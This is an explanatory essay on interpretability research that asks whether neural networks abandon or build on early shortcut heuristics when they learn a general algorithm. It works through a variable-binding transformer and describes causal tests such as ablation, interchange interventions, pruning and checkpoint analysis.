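# Do neural networks abandon or build on early shortcuts when they learn a general algorithm?

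## The question and the terms it needs

Neural networks often learn a crude rule for a task before they learn a procedure that solves it in general. For example, in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a network to read short computer programs and report the value of one variable. Early in training, the network mostly gave the number on line 1 or line 2 and was right 56% of the time. Later it learned to trace a variable back through the program to its number, and its accuracy passed 99.9%.

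By then, the network may have lost the first-line rule, it may still use the rule for programs where it works, or it may have built the tracing procedure partly out of it. These possibilities would be hard to tell apart on ordinary test programs. On unfamiliar programs, the networks can behave differently, because one that still relies on the rule is liable to fail where the rule does.

Wu and colleagues give this shortened example of a program:

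```
a = 1
b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
f = e
#c:
```

The last line is a query for c. Since c equals b, b equals a and a equals 1, the answer is 1, which is also the number on line 1. If the query were for f instead, the chain would run through e and d to 2, and the first-line rule would give the wrong number. The program with that query is therefore a *conflict input*, one on which the first-line rule and the full procedure give different answers.

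### How a transformer produces an answer

The network in this example is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which in the toy task are single characters. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which begins as a code for the token and then passes through several *layers*. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers, where what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

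Two kinds of component write to each token's stream. *Attention heads* move information between tokens. For instance, a head at the end of the program might fetch the digit from line 1. Feed-forward blocks work on each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the network multiplies the final token's stream by a matrix to get the *logits*, one score for each possible next token. The token with the highest score is the network's answer.

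Because the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them out component by component, in effect as

logits = xW + h₁W + h₂W + …

where x is the token's original code, each h is what one head or feed-forward block has written, and W is the matrix that turns the stream into scores. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) One component can raise the score for 1 while another raises the score for 2 by more, and then the network answers 2.

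The sum hides one thing, which is that later components read what earlier ones wrote. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a stripped-down transformer of two heads, A and then B, each of which simply multiplies its input by a matrix. Its logits expand to

xW + xAW + xBW + xABW

The terms xAW and xBW are the contributions that heads A and B each make on their own, and xABW is the contribution B makes by processing A's output. Disabling A removes both xAW and xABW, so A can affect the answer by adding to a score directly or by supplying input that B uses. An early shortcut can survive in either role.

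### Shortcuts, general mechanisms and grokking

Training sets the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what each component computes. At each *training step*, an optimiser measures the loss on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The loss is a number that falls as the network puts more probability on the right answers. Researchers save copies of the network during training, called *checkpoints*, to see when a rule appears and whether it later disappears.

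Many training runs also use *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total loss as

L = L_fit + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where L_fit measures the errors on the training data, θ stands for all the weights together and α sets the strength of the penalty. If a weight does nothing to reduce L_fit, the penalty shrinks it towards zero.

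A *shortcut heuristic* is a simple rule that gives the right answer on many training inputs without solving the task. The first-line rule works as well as it does because Wu and colleagues generated their programs with a procedure that favours long chains, which tend to start near the top. Line 1 also always holds a number, since it has no earlier variable to refer to. *Memorisation* is the extreme case of a shortcut, a separate rule for each training example, which gives perfect answers on the training data but doesn't help with any other input. The *general mechanism*, or systematic algorithm, is the internal procedure that solves the task for all inputs of its kind, which here means tracing variables. A *training transition* is a fairly abrupt change from one way of solving the task to another, such as the jump from 56% to 99% in the toy task.

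*Grokking* is a sharp rise in accuracy on unseen data long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, a small transformer learned from half of all possible equations in division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97. It answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do the same on the other half. The variable-tracing network went through a different kind of transition, since its early rule already worked on more than half of the unseen programs.

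### What can happen to a shortcut

Suppose that early in training one head, the copying head, copies the number on line 1 to the end of the program, and that a group of tracing heads develops later. (The heads and scores in this example are invented.) Five things could then happen to the copying head.

In *replacement*, the shortcut no longer affects any output. The copying head has gradually disappeared or now computes something else, and the tracing heads alone produce the 1 when the query is c and the 2 when it is f.

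If all or part of the shortcut still affects outputs alongside the general mechanism, the outcome is *layering*. One of its several forms is *division of labour*, in which the shortcut decides some inputs and the general mechanism decides the others. For example, the copying head supplies the answer for c, and the tracing heads supply the answer for f. To divide inputs this way, the network needs some signal of whether line 1 holds the right number, and a perfectly reliable signal would require tracing the variable anyway. A real division of labour is therefore likely to rest on a rough cue or to be incomplete.

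In *override*, the copying head still raises the score for the number on line 1 in every program, but the tracing heads outweigh it when the two favor different numbers. For example, the copying head might add 3 to that score while the tracing heads add 8 to the score for the correct number. When the queried variable is c, 1 gets 11. When it is f, 1 gets 3 and 2 gets 8, so the network answers 2. The copying head still cuts 2's lead over 1 from 8 to 5, and weakening the tracing heads enough will bring back the wrong answer.

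*Reuse* means that the general mechanism uses the shortcut's intermediate results as input. To apply the first-line rule, a network must identify which tokens are digits, and a tracing procedure needs the same information to find where a chain ends. If the tracing heads get this information from a component that first developed for the rule, then disabling that component disrupts the answers for both c and f. Head A plays this role in the term xABW.

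Finally, the shortcut may be *dormant*, meaning that it is still stored in the weights but affects no output until something else is disabled. For example, the copying head might still fetch the 1, but a later component might cancel it before it reaches the logits. Removing the copying head would then change nothing, while removing the later component would bring the 1 back. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such components, heads and neurons that read part of the stream and write back its negative. A dormant shortcut counts as neither replacement, because it is still in the weights, nor layering, because it affects no output.

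More than one of these outcomes can occur in the same network. Part of a shortcut may fade while the general mechanism reuses the rest, and a rule may determine the output for one group of inputs but be overridden for another.

### Two expectations

Research on grokking has encouraged the view that networks discard their early solution. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers learning modular addition. They describe a final "cleanup" phase in which weight decay removes the memorised answers. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied another toy problem, sparse parity, and describe two largely distinct subnetworks that compete. A dense subnetwork that generalises poorly dominates at first, and a sparse one dominates after the transition.

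Varma and colleagues offer a reason why training should weaken the early solution when a general mechanism also fits the training data. Larger logits for the right answers lower L_fit, but they need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. They call a mechanism more efficient if it produces a given logit from smaller weights. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient mechanism and weakening the other. Memorisation needs something extra for nearly every new example, while a general mechanism handles new examples without additions, so the general mechanism should be more efficient above some dataset size.

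This argument supports replacement less firmly than it may seem to. In a simplified model, Varma and colleagues show that the best trade-off can leave the less efficient mechanism with either no strength or a little, depending on how steeply the outputs grow with the weights. The part about dataset size applies to memorisation, not to the first-line rule, which needs the same weights whether there are a thousand programs or half a million. The rule's drawback is that it gives wrong answers on conflict inputs, and a network can correct those by outweighing the rule without removing it.

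The rival expectation is that learning accumulates. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks to sort inputs, mostly images, into two classes. They found that a linear classifier, which just takes a weighted sum of the input values and checks whether it passes a threshold, could account for almost all of the networks' early success. They conjecture that training generally starts with the simpler parts of the final solution and retains them as it adds more complex ones. Their evidence for retention is a quantity they call performance correlation:

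μ = I(L; Y) − I(L; Y | F)

Here Y is the correct label, L the linear classifier's answer and F the network's answer. The first term is the information that L carries about the label, and the second is the part of it that F does not provide. Later in training, μ stayed level, close to I(L; Y), so the networks had not lost what the linear classifier got right.

That is evidence about the network's answers and only weak evidence about its components. If a network is always right, F determines Y, so the second term is zero and μ reaches I(L; Y) for any simple classifier, even one that has left no trace in the weights. The plateau is informative where the network still makes errors, but it still cannot distinguish a network that kept the linear rule from one that learned a better rule that is also right wherever the linear rule is.

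Later work argues for accumulation by intervening on a network's components. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) argue that a language model came to generalise by adding heads that depend on earlier ones, which compute simple features such as word overlap. Wu and colleagues write that their network's final solution "builds upon, rather than replaces" its early heuristics, and contrast this with the usual account of grokking. The claims differ slightly. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen claim that the new heads reuse the earlier ones, while "builds upon" could describe any form of layering, and Wu and colleagues also say that the general mechanism overrides the heuristics where necessary.

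The two expectations also rest on different training set-ups. Nanda and colleagues used a weight-decay coefficient of 1 and a learning rate (which scales the size of each step) of 0.001. Wu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001 and a learning rate of at most 0.0001. Both teams used the AdamW optimiser, which in its usual implementation shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the product of these two numbers. An unused weight would lose over 60% of its size within 1,000 steps in the modular-addition network, but at most about 0.1% over all 105,400 steps in the variable-tracing network, where decay would therefore hardly have removed even an unused shortcut. Nakkiran and colleagues used no weight decay, although their preliminary experiments suggested that this choice made little difference. Late generalisation does not by itself show that decay has removed anything,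 because Power and colleagues also saw it in their division run, which had no weight decay.

### Why test accuracy cannot settle the matter

Test accuracy is the share of held-out inputs on which the right answer gets the highest logit, regardless of which components produced that logit. In the toy task, a network with any of the five fates can answer 1 for c and 2 for f, and so reach perfect accuracy. The override network has a smaller margin on f, which would slightly raise its loss but not change its accuracy. Test programs also usually come from the same generator as the training programs, so they repeat the regularities that make the shortcut work.

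Models that score about equally well on an ordinary test can differ widely on examples that defeat simple rules. Bhaskar and colleagues trained one language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then cut it down to about half its components in twelve different ways. All twelve versions stayed within 3% of the full model's accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but on one set of sentences that defeat simple rules, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

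Changing the length of the programs revealed that the variable-tracing network used a shortcut. Wu and colleagues trained it on programs with 16 lines of assignments, then tested it on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high across most lengths when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

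## How causal tests distinguish replacement from layering

The drop in accuracy at unfamiliar program lengths shows that line 1 still matters to the variable-tracing network, but division of labour, override and reuse could each cause that drop. Accuracy curves over training don't identify the mechanism either, because they show when a network stopped making a certain kind of mistake but not what happened to the components that used to cause it.

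A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the number on line 1, from a network's activations at one place, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 2. If the probe succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the information is present at that place, but the network may not use it. A probe can detect the number just as easily when no later component reads it as when it determines the answer.

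The next layer may also remove what the probe has found. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open language models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If layers only added new information or reinforced old information, the values would be around zero or positive. In five of the families, the value for adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had added. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern. The finding is a reason not to assume that information present at one layer reaches the output. It is not evidence that any particular shortcut gets erased, because cosine similarity does not show which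 information the next layer removes.

Probes are still useful for deciding where to intervene. Wu and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find the parts of the stream that carry numbers and variable names, then swapped those parts between programs to check that the answer changed accordingly. The swap is the causal test because it changes something inside the network, so its effect on the answer can be measured.

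### An invented program

The program below is invented, and so are the scores that go with it.

```
a = 3
b = 8
c = a
d = b
#d:
```

The correct answer is 8 but the first-line rule gives 3, so this is a conflict input. Suppose the tracing heads from the earlier example add 6 to the logit of the correct number, and the copying head, if it is still active, adds 2 to the logit of the number on line 1. (These scores differ from the earlier ones only to avoid confusion with the digits.) In an override network, 8 has a logit of 6, 3 has a logit of 2, and every other digit has a logit of 0.

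### Ablation

In an *ablation*, the researcher feeds a program to the network, disables one or more components by overwriting their output, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the logits with those of a normal run. Research teams use different replacement values. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, use zeros. Bhaskar and colleagues use the component's average output over the training data. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use the component's output on another prompt, and they repeat this with 15 different prompts because single replacements give noisy results.

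Ablating the tracing heads in the invented program shows what the network can do without them. If the copying head still raises the logit of 3, that logit stays at 2 while all the others are 0, and the network answers 3. If the shortcut is gone, all the logits are 0 and the network guesses. A guess will sometimes be 3, so the test needs many programs and a comparison with chance. The comparison is easiest when there are only two possible answers. Chou and Hoang treat accuracy near zero on conflict inputs as the sign of a shortcut, since guessing would give about 50%.

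The opposite test is to ablate the copying head. In the override network, the answer stays 8 but its lead over 3 grows from 4 to 6, so a researcher who recorded only the answers would wrongly conclude that the head did nothing.

An ablation can change the logits by more than one path, and McGrath and colleagues use two standard definitions from causal inference to keep the paths apart:

total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z)

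direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z)

Y is the logit of interest, z is the component's normal output, and z′ is its replacement. M = m means all other components keep their outputs from the normal run, so those downstream can't respond to the replacement. In the two-head transformer from the previous section, head A's direct effect comes from the term xAW, while its total effect also includes xABW.

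Comparing a component's direct and total effects helps distinguish override from reuse. In the simplest case, an overridden copying head acts directly on the logits. A component that only gives the tracing heads the positions of the digits has a large total effect on the choice between numbers, but little or no direct effect.

### Interchange intervention

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a base and a source. Here the base is the invented program, and the source is the same program with `a = 5` on line 1, which leaves the answer at 8. The researcher runs the source and records one activation, here the copying head's output at the last token. The researcher then runs the base, replaces the head's output with the recorded one, lets the later layers run as usual, and reads the logit of 5. Because 5 appears nowhere in the base program, a rise in its logit must come from the swap.

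In the override network, 5 rises from 0 to 2 and 3 falls from 2 to 0. In a network where the head no longer affects the output, neither changes. Unlike an ablation, the swap leaves the tracing heads intact and uses an activation that the network produced on a real program.

A simple check before the swap is to run the source program unchanged and compare the logit of 5 with its value in the normal run of the base. If the logit is no higher, line 1 has no net influence on it in this program. If it is higher, the copying head may be the cause, but a tracing head that attends slightly to the wrong line would have the same effect, so the swap has to target one component at a time.

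Researchers often summarise many swaps by the share in which the network's top answer changes as predicted. This measure would miss an overridden shortcut, because the swap raises 5 only to 2 and the top answer is still 8.

A swap can also cover part of an activation. If h is the stream at the chosen place and the rows of R are a few perpendicular directions in it, then

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

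This swap replaces the base's values along those directions with the source's and leaves the rest of the base's stream unchanged. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses a common method that trains R so that the swaps have the effect the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Because R is trained to make the swaps succeed, a successful swap is weaker evidence than it would be for a head chosen in advance.

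Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping selected directions in a network's activations can produce "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition of an illusion includes even sensible explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice come from how Makelov's team did its training and evaluation. The dispute does not concern swapping the whole output of an attention head.

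### Agreement inputs and conflict inputs

If the last line of the invented program asks for c instead of d, the answer is 3, which is also the number on line 1. The shortcut and the general mechanism then both give 3 for this program and 5 for the source program. If the researcher changes line 1 and the answer changes with it, either procedure could be responsible.

A test on such inputs therefore has to identify which route the number takes to the output. One way is to swap only the copying head's output. If the answer changes to 5, that head was deciding it. If the score for 5 rises to 2 while the score for 3 falls from 8 to 6, the head was contributing to an answer that the tracing heads would have given anyway. Another way is to follow the number from token to token, as Wu and colleagues did when they checked whether a changed number reached the last token straight after the first layer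 or moved along the chain of variables.

Evidence about the route can show that a shortcut is active when it gives the right answer, but not what happens when it gives the wrong one. When copying would give the wrong number, the network might switch the copying head off, or leave it on and outweigh it. To show override, a researcher has to find that the head still raises the wrong number's score. This can only be tested on conflict inputs, where the shortcut and the general algorithm give different answers.

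The table lists the predictions for the invented program under each possible fate of the shortcut. For reuse, the surviving part is assumed only to mark where the digits are.

| Fate of the shortcut | Query d (conflict): swap the shortcut's output to that for 5 | Query d (conflict): ablate the tracing heads | Query c (agreement): swap the shortcut's output to that for 5 | Either query: ablate what is left of the shortcut |
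|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 5 does not move | Guess | Answer stays 3, 5 does not move | No change, unless the component now has another job |
| Division of labour | 5 does not move | Guess | Answer becomes 5 | Errors on query c only |
| Override | 5 rises, answer stays 8 | Answer 3 | 5 rises, answer stays 3 | Same answers; the right number's lead grows on d and shrinks on c |
| Reuse | 5 does not move | Guess, perhaps among the digits in the program | Answer stays 3, 5 does not move | Errors on both queries |
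| Dormant shortcut | 5 does not move | Answer 3 if the tracing heads were holding the shortcut back, otherwise a guess | Answer stays 3, 5 does not move | No change |

These cases are idealized. If the network divides its inputs by a rough cue, it will also use the shortcut on some conflict programs and get them wrong. If the reused part carries the number itself and not just its position, the swap on query c can change the answer to 5, as it would under a division of labour. The researcher then needs to compare direct and total effects to distinguish reuse from a division of labour.

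Some fates of the shortcut would produce mostly the same test results. A dormant shortcut can match replacement in every column, because something other than the tracing heads may be suppressing it. If training has turned a copying head into a tracing head, that counts as replacement, but ablating the head causes errors on both queries, as in reuse.

### Pruning to a subnetwork

Pruning searches for a part of the network that can do the task without the rest. Bhaskar and colleagues give each attention head and feed-forward block a mask value, where 1 keeps the component and 0 replaces its output with its average output. They freeze the network's weights and adjust the mask values between 0 and 1 by gradient descent, so that the pruned network's predictions stay close to the full network's. A penalty pushes the mask towards a target size, and at the end a threshold sets every value to 0 or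 1. The researcher then tests the surviving subnetwork, ideally on conflict inputs as well as ordinary ones.

Bhaskar and colleagues prune whole heads and blocks rather than single weights, partly because a search over single weights can be flexible enough to find a subnetwork that behaves nothing like the original. They produced twelve pruned versions from different random starting points because a single search returns only one subnetwork that performs the task, and there may be many.

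The subnetwork that generalises should contain the shortcut's components if the new solution reuses the old one, and should share few components with the shortcut's subnetwork if the new solution replaces it. Bhaskar and colleagues also track the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy comes within 3% of the full model's. If a dense early solution were competing with a sparse later one, this size should fall when the network starts to generalise, but in their language model it rose. The rise supports reuse only together with the overlap, because the new procedure could simply need more heads than the old rule did.

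Testing a subnetwork shows what some components can do with the others disabled, but they may behave differently in the full network. Pruning the invented network down to its copying head would not show whether the full network overrides that head, uses it only for certain programs or cancels its output, because the pruned network would output 3 in each case.

### Repeating a test across checkpoints

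A researcher can run any of these tests on every saved copy of the network, keeping the inputs and the intervention the same, and plot the size of the effect against the training step. Wu and colleagues did this with swaps at a few chosen positions in the network. Chou and Hoang did this for every attention head, both by zeroing the head and by swapping its activations between agreement and conflict inputs.

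A series of tests during training can separate outcomes that look alike at the end. If the copying head raised the score of the line-1 number before the transition and later turned into a tracing head, its early effect will fade as the new one appears. If the tracing heads reuse a digit-finding component, that component should keep finding digits through the transition, and more of the later heads should come to depend on it. A test of the finished network shows only that disabling the component does damage.

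Saphra (2022), in *Interpretability Creationism*, argues more generally for studying how a model developed. She opens with the example of birds that feed cuckoo chicks. For centuries, Europeans thought these birds were generous hosts, and it was hard to see that they were being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved. Similarly, a component of a finished model may be left over from earlier in training. A researcher who looks only at the finished model is liable to invent a purpose for it, but the checkpoints may show that it served an early rule the model no longer follows.

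Checkpoints show where a component came from, but finding out what it does now requires intervening on the final network. A component that began as part of a shortcut may now be indispensable, and one that appeared late may do nothing.

The choice of checkpoints and positions can also hide a shortcut or its fading. Chou and Hoang save a copy of the network whenever accuracy on conflict inputs has changed by ten percentage points. This captures the transition well, but it could miss a shortcut fading slowly while accuracy stays at 100%. And if a researcher chooses which positions to test from the finished network alone, an early shortcut that used other heads will not appear in the plot.

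### Compensation for ablated components

The invented example assumes that the rest of the network works as before when a researcher disables one part. McGrath and colleagues found that this assumption often fails in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each layer in turn. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because it also includes any damage in later layers.

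"The Hydra Effect" found two reasons why removing an attention layer can lower the leading token's score less than expected. A later attention layer increased its own contribution when an earlier one was removed, which the paper calls the *Hydra effect*. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less after the removal. At the middle layers, where both responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

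McGrath and colleagues use a small formula to show how an ablation can have no effect at all. Let a component output x, which normally equals some input u, and let a later component add f:

y = x + f(x, u)

If f = −x, the later component erases whatever the earlier one writes, and y is always 0. If instead f is 0 when x = u but becomes u when x differs, the later component is a backup, and y is always u. In both cases, setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged.

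The copying head is a dormant shortcut in the first case and an active one with a backup in the second. A head that has faded away would give the same null result, so that result fits three different histories. The direct effect is more informative. Setting x to 0 while holding f at its normal value lowers y by u in both of McGrath's cases, but has no effect on y if the head has faded. The normal value of f then distinguishes erasure, where it is −u, from a backup, where it is 0.

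Compensation can also distort the results of ablating the general mechanism. If backup heads take over the tracing, the network still answers 8 and the shortcut stays hidden. If the network answers 3, the answer may come from components that have no influence in normal runs, in which case the shortcut is dormant rather than overridden. The swap on the intact network distinguishes these two possibilities.

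McGrath and colleagues studied one large model on one kind of task, so it is unclear how far this applies to small networks like the variable-tracing one. However, the layers that Patrawala and colleagues studied correct each other in ordinary runs, without any ablation. The correction also strengthens when the previous layer contributes more strongly, so the next layer may also undo part of a swap.

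### Activations outside their normal range

The choice of replacement value can also make the result ambiguous. A head that always writes something may never output zeros in normal use, so later components haven't been trained on a residual stream that lacks its contribution. If accuracy falls to chance when the tracing heads are zeroed, the shortcut may be gone, or it may still exist in later components but be disrupted by the unusual stream.

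Replacing the tracing heads' output with an average keeps it closer to the normal range than zeros do, but the average can still be a blend that no program produces. An output taken from another program is realistic but carries information about that program. If that program's answer is 6, the network will probably answer 6, which is neither a guess nor the shortcut's answer. The researcher then has to average the results over many source programs and check whether 3 keeps an advantage over the other wrong digits. A result that holds under all three kinds of replacement is much more reliable than one that depends on using zeros.

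### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

Pruning and many other ways of describing what a head does replace the network with a simpler version. This version may match the network's output on every familiar input but compute it differently. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that had learned to close nested brackets of 20 types. To close a bracket, the second layer has to find the most recent one that is still open. The researchers compressed the vectors that determine where this layer attends, in some cases to as few as four dimensions.

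On familiar bracket structures, the compressed model gave nearly the same predictions as the original. On new structures, where the original was almost always right, the two often disagreed. The compressed vectors kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, but lost the finer detail the original needed to generalise. Anyone studying the compressed version would have underestimated the network and might have mistaken a general mechanism for a shortcut.

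A simplified model can also do better than the original. When the researchers forced the same layer to attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention, the simplified model did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training. It was faithful to the original on the other tests with unfamiliar inputs, so faithfulness on one such test does not guarantee faithfulness on another.

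In larger transformers that predicted computer code, the compressed and original models differed most when they had to repeat a name from earlier in the program, a task close to variable tracing. Compressing one head cut agreement with the original model to 75% on the programming language it was trained on, and to as little as 61% on others. Researchers who claim that a subnetwork contains "the shortcut" or "the general mechanism" therefore need to compare it with the full network on conflict inputs and unfamiliar lengths.

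### Averages and combined causal models

Suppose that swapping the copying head's output changes the answer in 40% of programs. The head might determine the answer in those programs and contribute nothing in the rest, which would be a division of labour. Or it might contribute equally in every program but change the answer only where the tracing heads' contribution is weak. Both cases give the same average, so only a breakdown by type of input can distinguish them. Wu and colleagues grouped their results by the length of the chain and the line that holds the answer, and found that the number's route through the network differed between groups.

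Such a breakdown works if the researcher can guess the relevant groups in advance. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, looked for the groups in the results instead. They took 1,000 examples of a sentence-inference task and linked two examples whenever swaps in both directions had the effect a proposed algorithm predicted. Then they searched for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. The proposed algorithm describes the network perfectly on that set, but the standard is strict, since one failed swap between two examples keeps them from both being included.

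Pîslar and colleagues relax the standard by allowing several algorithms at once. They write each candidate as a *causal model*, a set of named variables with rules for computing one from another. The combined model assigns each input to one candidate, or to a trivial model that specifies no inner steps if none fits. *Faithfulness* is the share of swaps that come out as predicted, and *strength* is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. A researcher can always raise faithfulness by explaining fewer inputs, which lowers strength.

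The method scores swaps between all pairs of inputs under each candidate. For each candidate, it then collects the inputs with the most successful swaps for as long as their average stays at the chosen level of faithfulness. It assigns the largest of these groups to its candidate and repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers and to evaluate short logical expressions, then tested whether combining candidate explanations of its computation covered more inputs than single candidates did. On the logic task, when they required perfect faithfulness, single candidates covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% faithfulness, single candidates covered every input, so combining them gained nothing.

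The candidates in these experiments were different stages or orderings of one correct calculation, not a shortcut and a general mechanism. But the method would apply directly to the toy task, with "take the number on line 1" as one candidate and variable tracing as the other. If the network used the shortcut on some programs and tracing on others, the search would find two large groups of programs. Because the search groups programs by whether the swaps succeed, the groups would be convincing only if the programs in each shared some other feature, such as having the answer on line 1, and new programs with that feature behaved the same way.

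Override does not fit this scheme, because the scheme assigns each input to a single candidate, while in an overriding network both procedures contribute to the scores for the same program. If the tracing heads outweighed the copying head by 6 to 2 on a program, the scheme would assign that program to the tracing candidate and leave out the copying head's contribution.

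## Variable binding: a transformer that keeps a first-line shortcut

Wu and colleagues claim that their variable-tracing network kept the first-line rule to the end of training, and that the tracing procedure overrides the rule where it would give the wrong number. Their swaps support the first claim well. To support the second, they would need to change the number on line 1 when it is irrelevant to the query, and they don't report that experiment.

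### The task and the network

Each program has 16 lines of assignments followed by a query. Here is a shortened, invented example:

```
a = 4
m = a
b = 8
q = b
k = b
z = q
#z:
```

Line 6 sets z equal to q, line 4 sets q equal to b, and line 3 sets b equal to 8, so z is 8. Tracing this chain takes three steps, or *hops*, and the real programs need between one and four. The other three lines are distractors. Lines 1 and 2 form a separate chain, and line 5 branches off from the chain for z. The first-line rule would give 4, which is wrong for z but right for m.

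A random generator produces the programs. Line 1 always gets a digit, and each later line gets a digit with 30% probability or an earlier variable with 70% probability. The generator picks that variable with a probability proportional to the cube of its chain's length, so a chain of three lines is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. It picks the query in the same way, then discards programs until chains of one, two, three and four hops are equally common.

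Wu and colleagues chose the cubic weighting to block a different shortcut. In early experiments with simpler programs, networks could do well by giving the value of the longest chain. The weighting produces several long chains per program, so networks can no longer identify the right one by its length. But it also makes line 1 a better guess. A chain that starts there has the most lines to grow in, and once it is longer than the others, the weighting tends to keep it longer.

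The network is a transformer with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters. It was trained from random weights using only these programs, with 450,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 49,000 for testing. Training made 15 passes through the data in batches of 64 programs, or about 105,400 steps. The weight decay was too weak to remove even an unused shortcut, so if an early rule disappeared from this network, something else must have caused it.

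### Three phases of training

In the first 800 steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy was about 12%, close to the 10% that guessing would give. Accuracy then jumped to 56% by about step 1,200 and stayed near that level until step 14,000.

During this second phase, the network used the first-line rule (the line-1 heuristic) and a line-2 heuristic, which gives the number on line 2 if there is one. The network was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. It did better on longer chains, because these tend to start early in the program. Accuracy on one-hop programs improved more slowly, because their answer can be on any line.

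The line-1 heuristic could solve at most about 62% of the test set, because the network solved over 90% of the programs with an answer on line 1 but only 56% of all programs. To solve the rest, the network had to learn something else.

In the third phase, accuracy rose from 56% to 99% and eventually passed 99.9%, regardless of how long the chain was or which line held the answer. The paper puts the start of this phase at step 34,000, but its plots and its companion website, Variable Scope, put it at step 14,000. Accuracy probably climbed during the 20,000 steps in between.

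Variable Scope presents this history as an example of grokking, although the network had seen its training data only about twice by step 14,000. In a separate run, Wu and colleagues withheld 10% of the possible variable-digit pairs from training. Accuracy followed nearly the same course, so the network had not simply memorised which digit goes with which variable.

### Two routes to the answer

Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out how the fully trained network reaches its answers. While the network ran on a base program, they replaced its residual stream, one token and one layer at a time, with the values from a source program. The source differs from the base only in the digit at the root of the queried chain. For the query z, line 3 might become `b = 5`. The *patching success rate* is the share of test programs in which the replacement changes the answer to the new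 digit.

They made these swaps at the right-hand side of each assignment in the chain (in the example, the 8 on line 3, the b on line 4 and the q on line 6). They also swapped the stream at the queried variable on the last line and at the colon after it, where the network produces its answer.

If the answer is on line 1 and the chain has at least two hops, as with the query m, the model copies the number directly to the colon token by the end of layer 1. Swapping the colon's residual stream at that point changes the answer.

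If the answer is further down, the number moves along the chain instead, mostly in layers 6 to 9. For the query z, the 8 would pass from line 3 to the b on line 4, then to the q on line 6, and then to the queried z. It would reach the colon only in the last layers.

Wu and colleagues also swapped the outputs of single attention heads to see which ones move the number. They label heads by layer and position, so 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6. The first hop depends mainly on head 6.5 and to a lesser extent on 7.7. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 handle most of the second and third hops, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 move the result to the colon. Head 8.3 is involved in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the network represents the number similarly at each step.

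All of these heads belong to the tracing procedure. The head analysis included only programs with an answer after line 2, so it could not identify the heads that carry the number from line 1 to the colon. Without a list of components to ablate, the shortcut is harder to study than the tracing procedure that was supposed to replace it.

Two groups of programs fit the pattern less well. The network seems to use both routes for one-hop programs with an answer on line 1. In four-hop programs, the signal disappears after the second stop on the chain, yet the network still answers correctly, so a test that changes one token at a time must miss part of the number's path.

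A possible explanation is that the network works on several parts of the chain at once. *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer*, an undated personal post inspired by the same project, describes small transformers trained on a modified version of the task. Their attention patterns suggest that these models look up each variable's reference in parallel, so one layer can shorten a chain by more than one step. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, predict similar multi-step jumps from theory. If this happens in four-hop programs, swapping the number at one stop would leave an intact copy at another.

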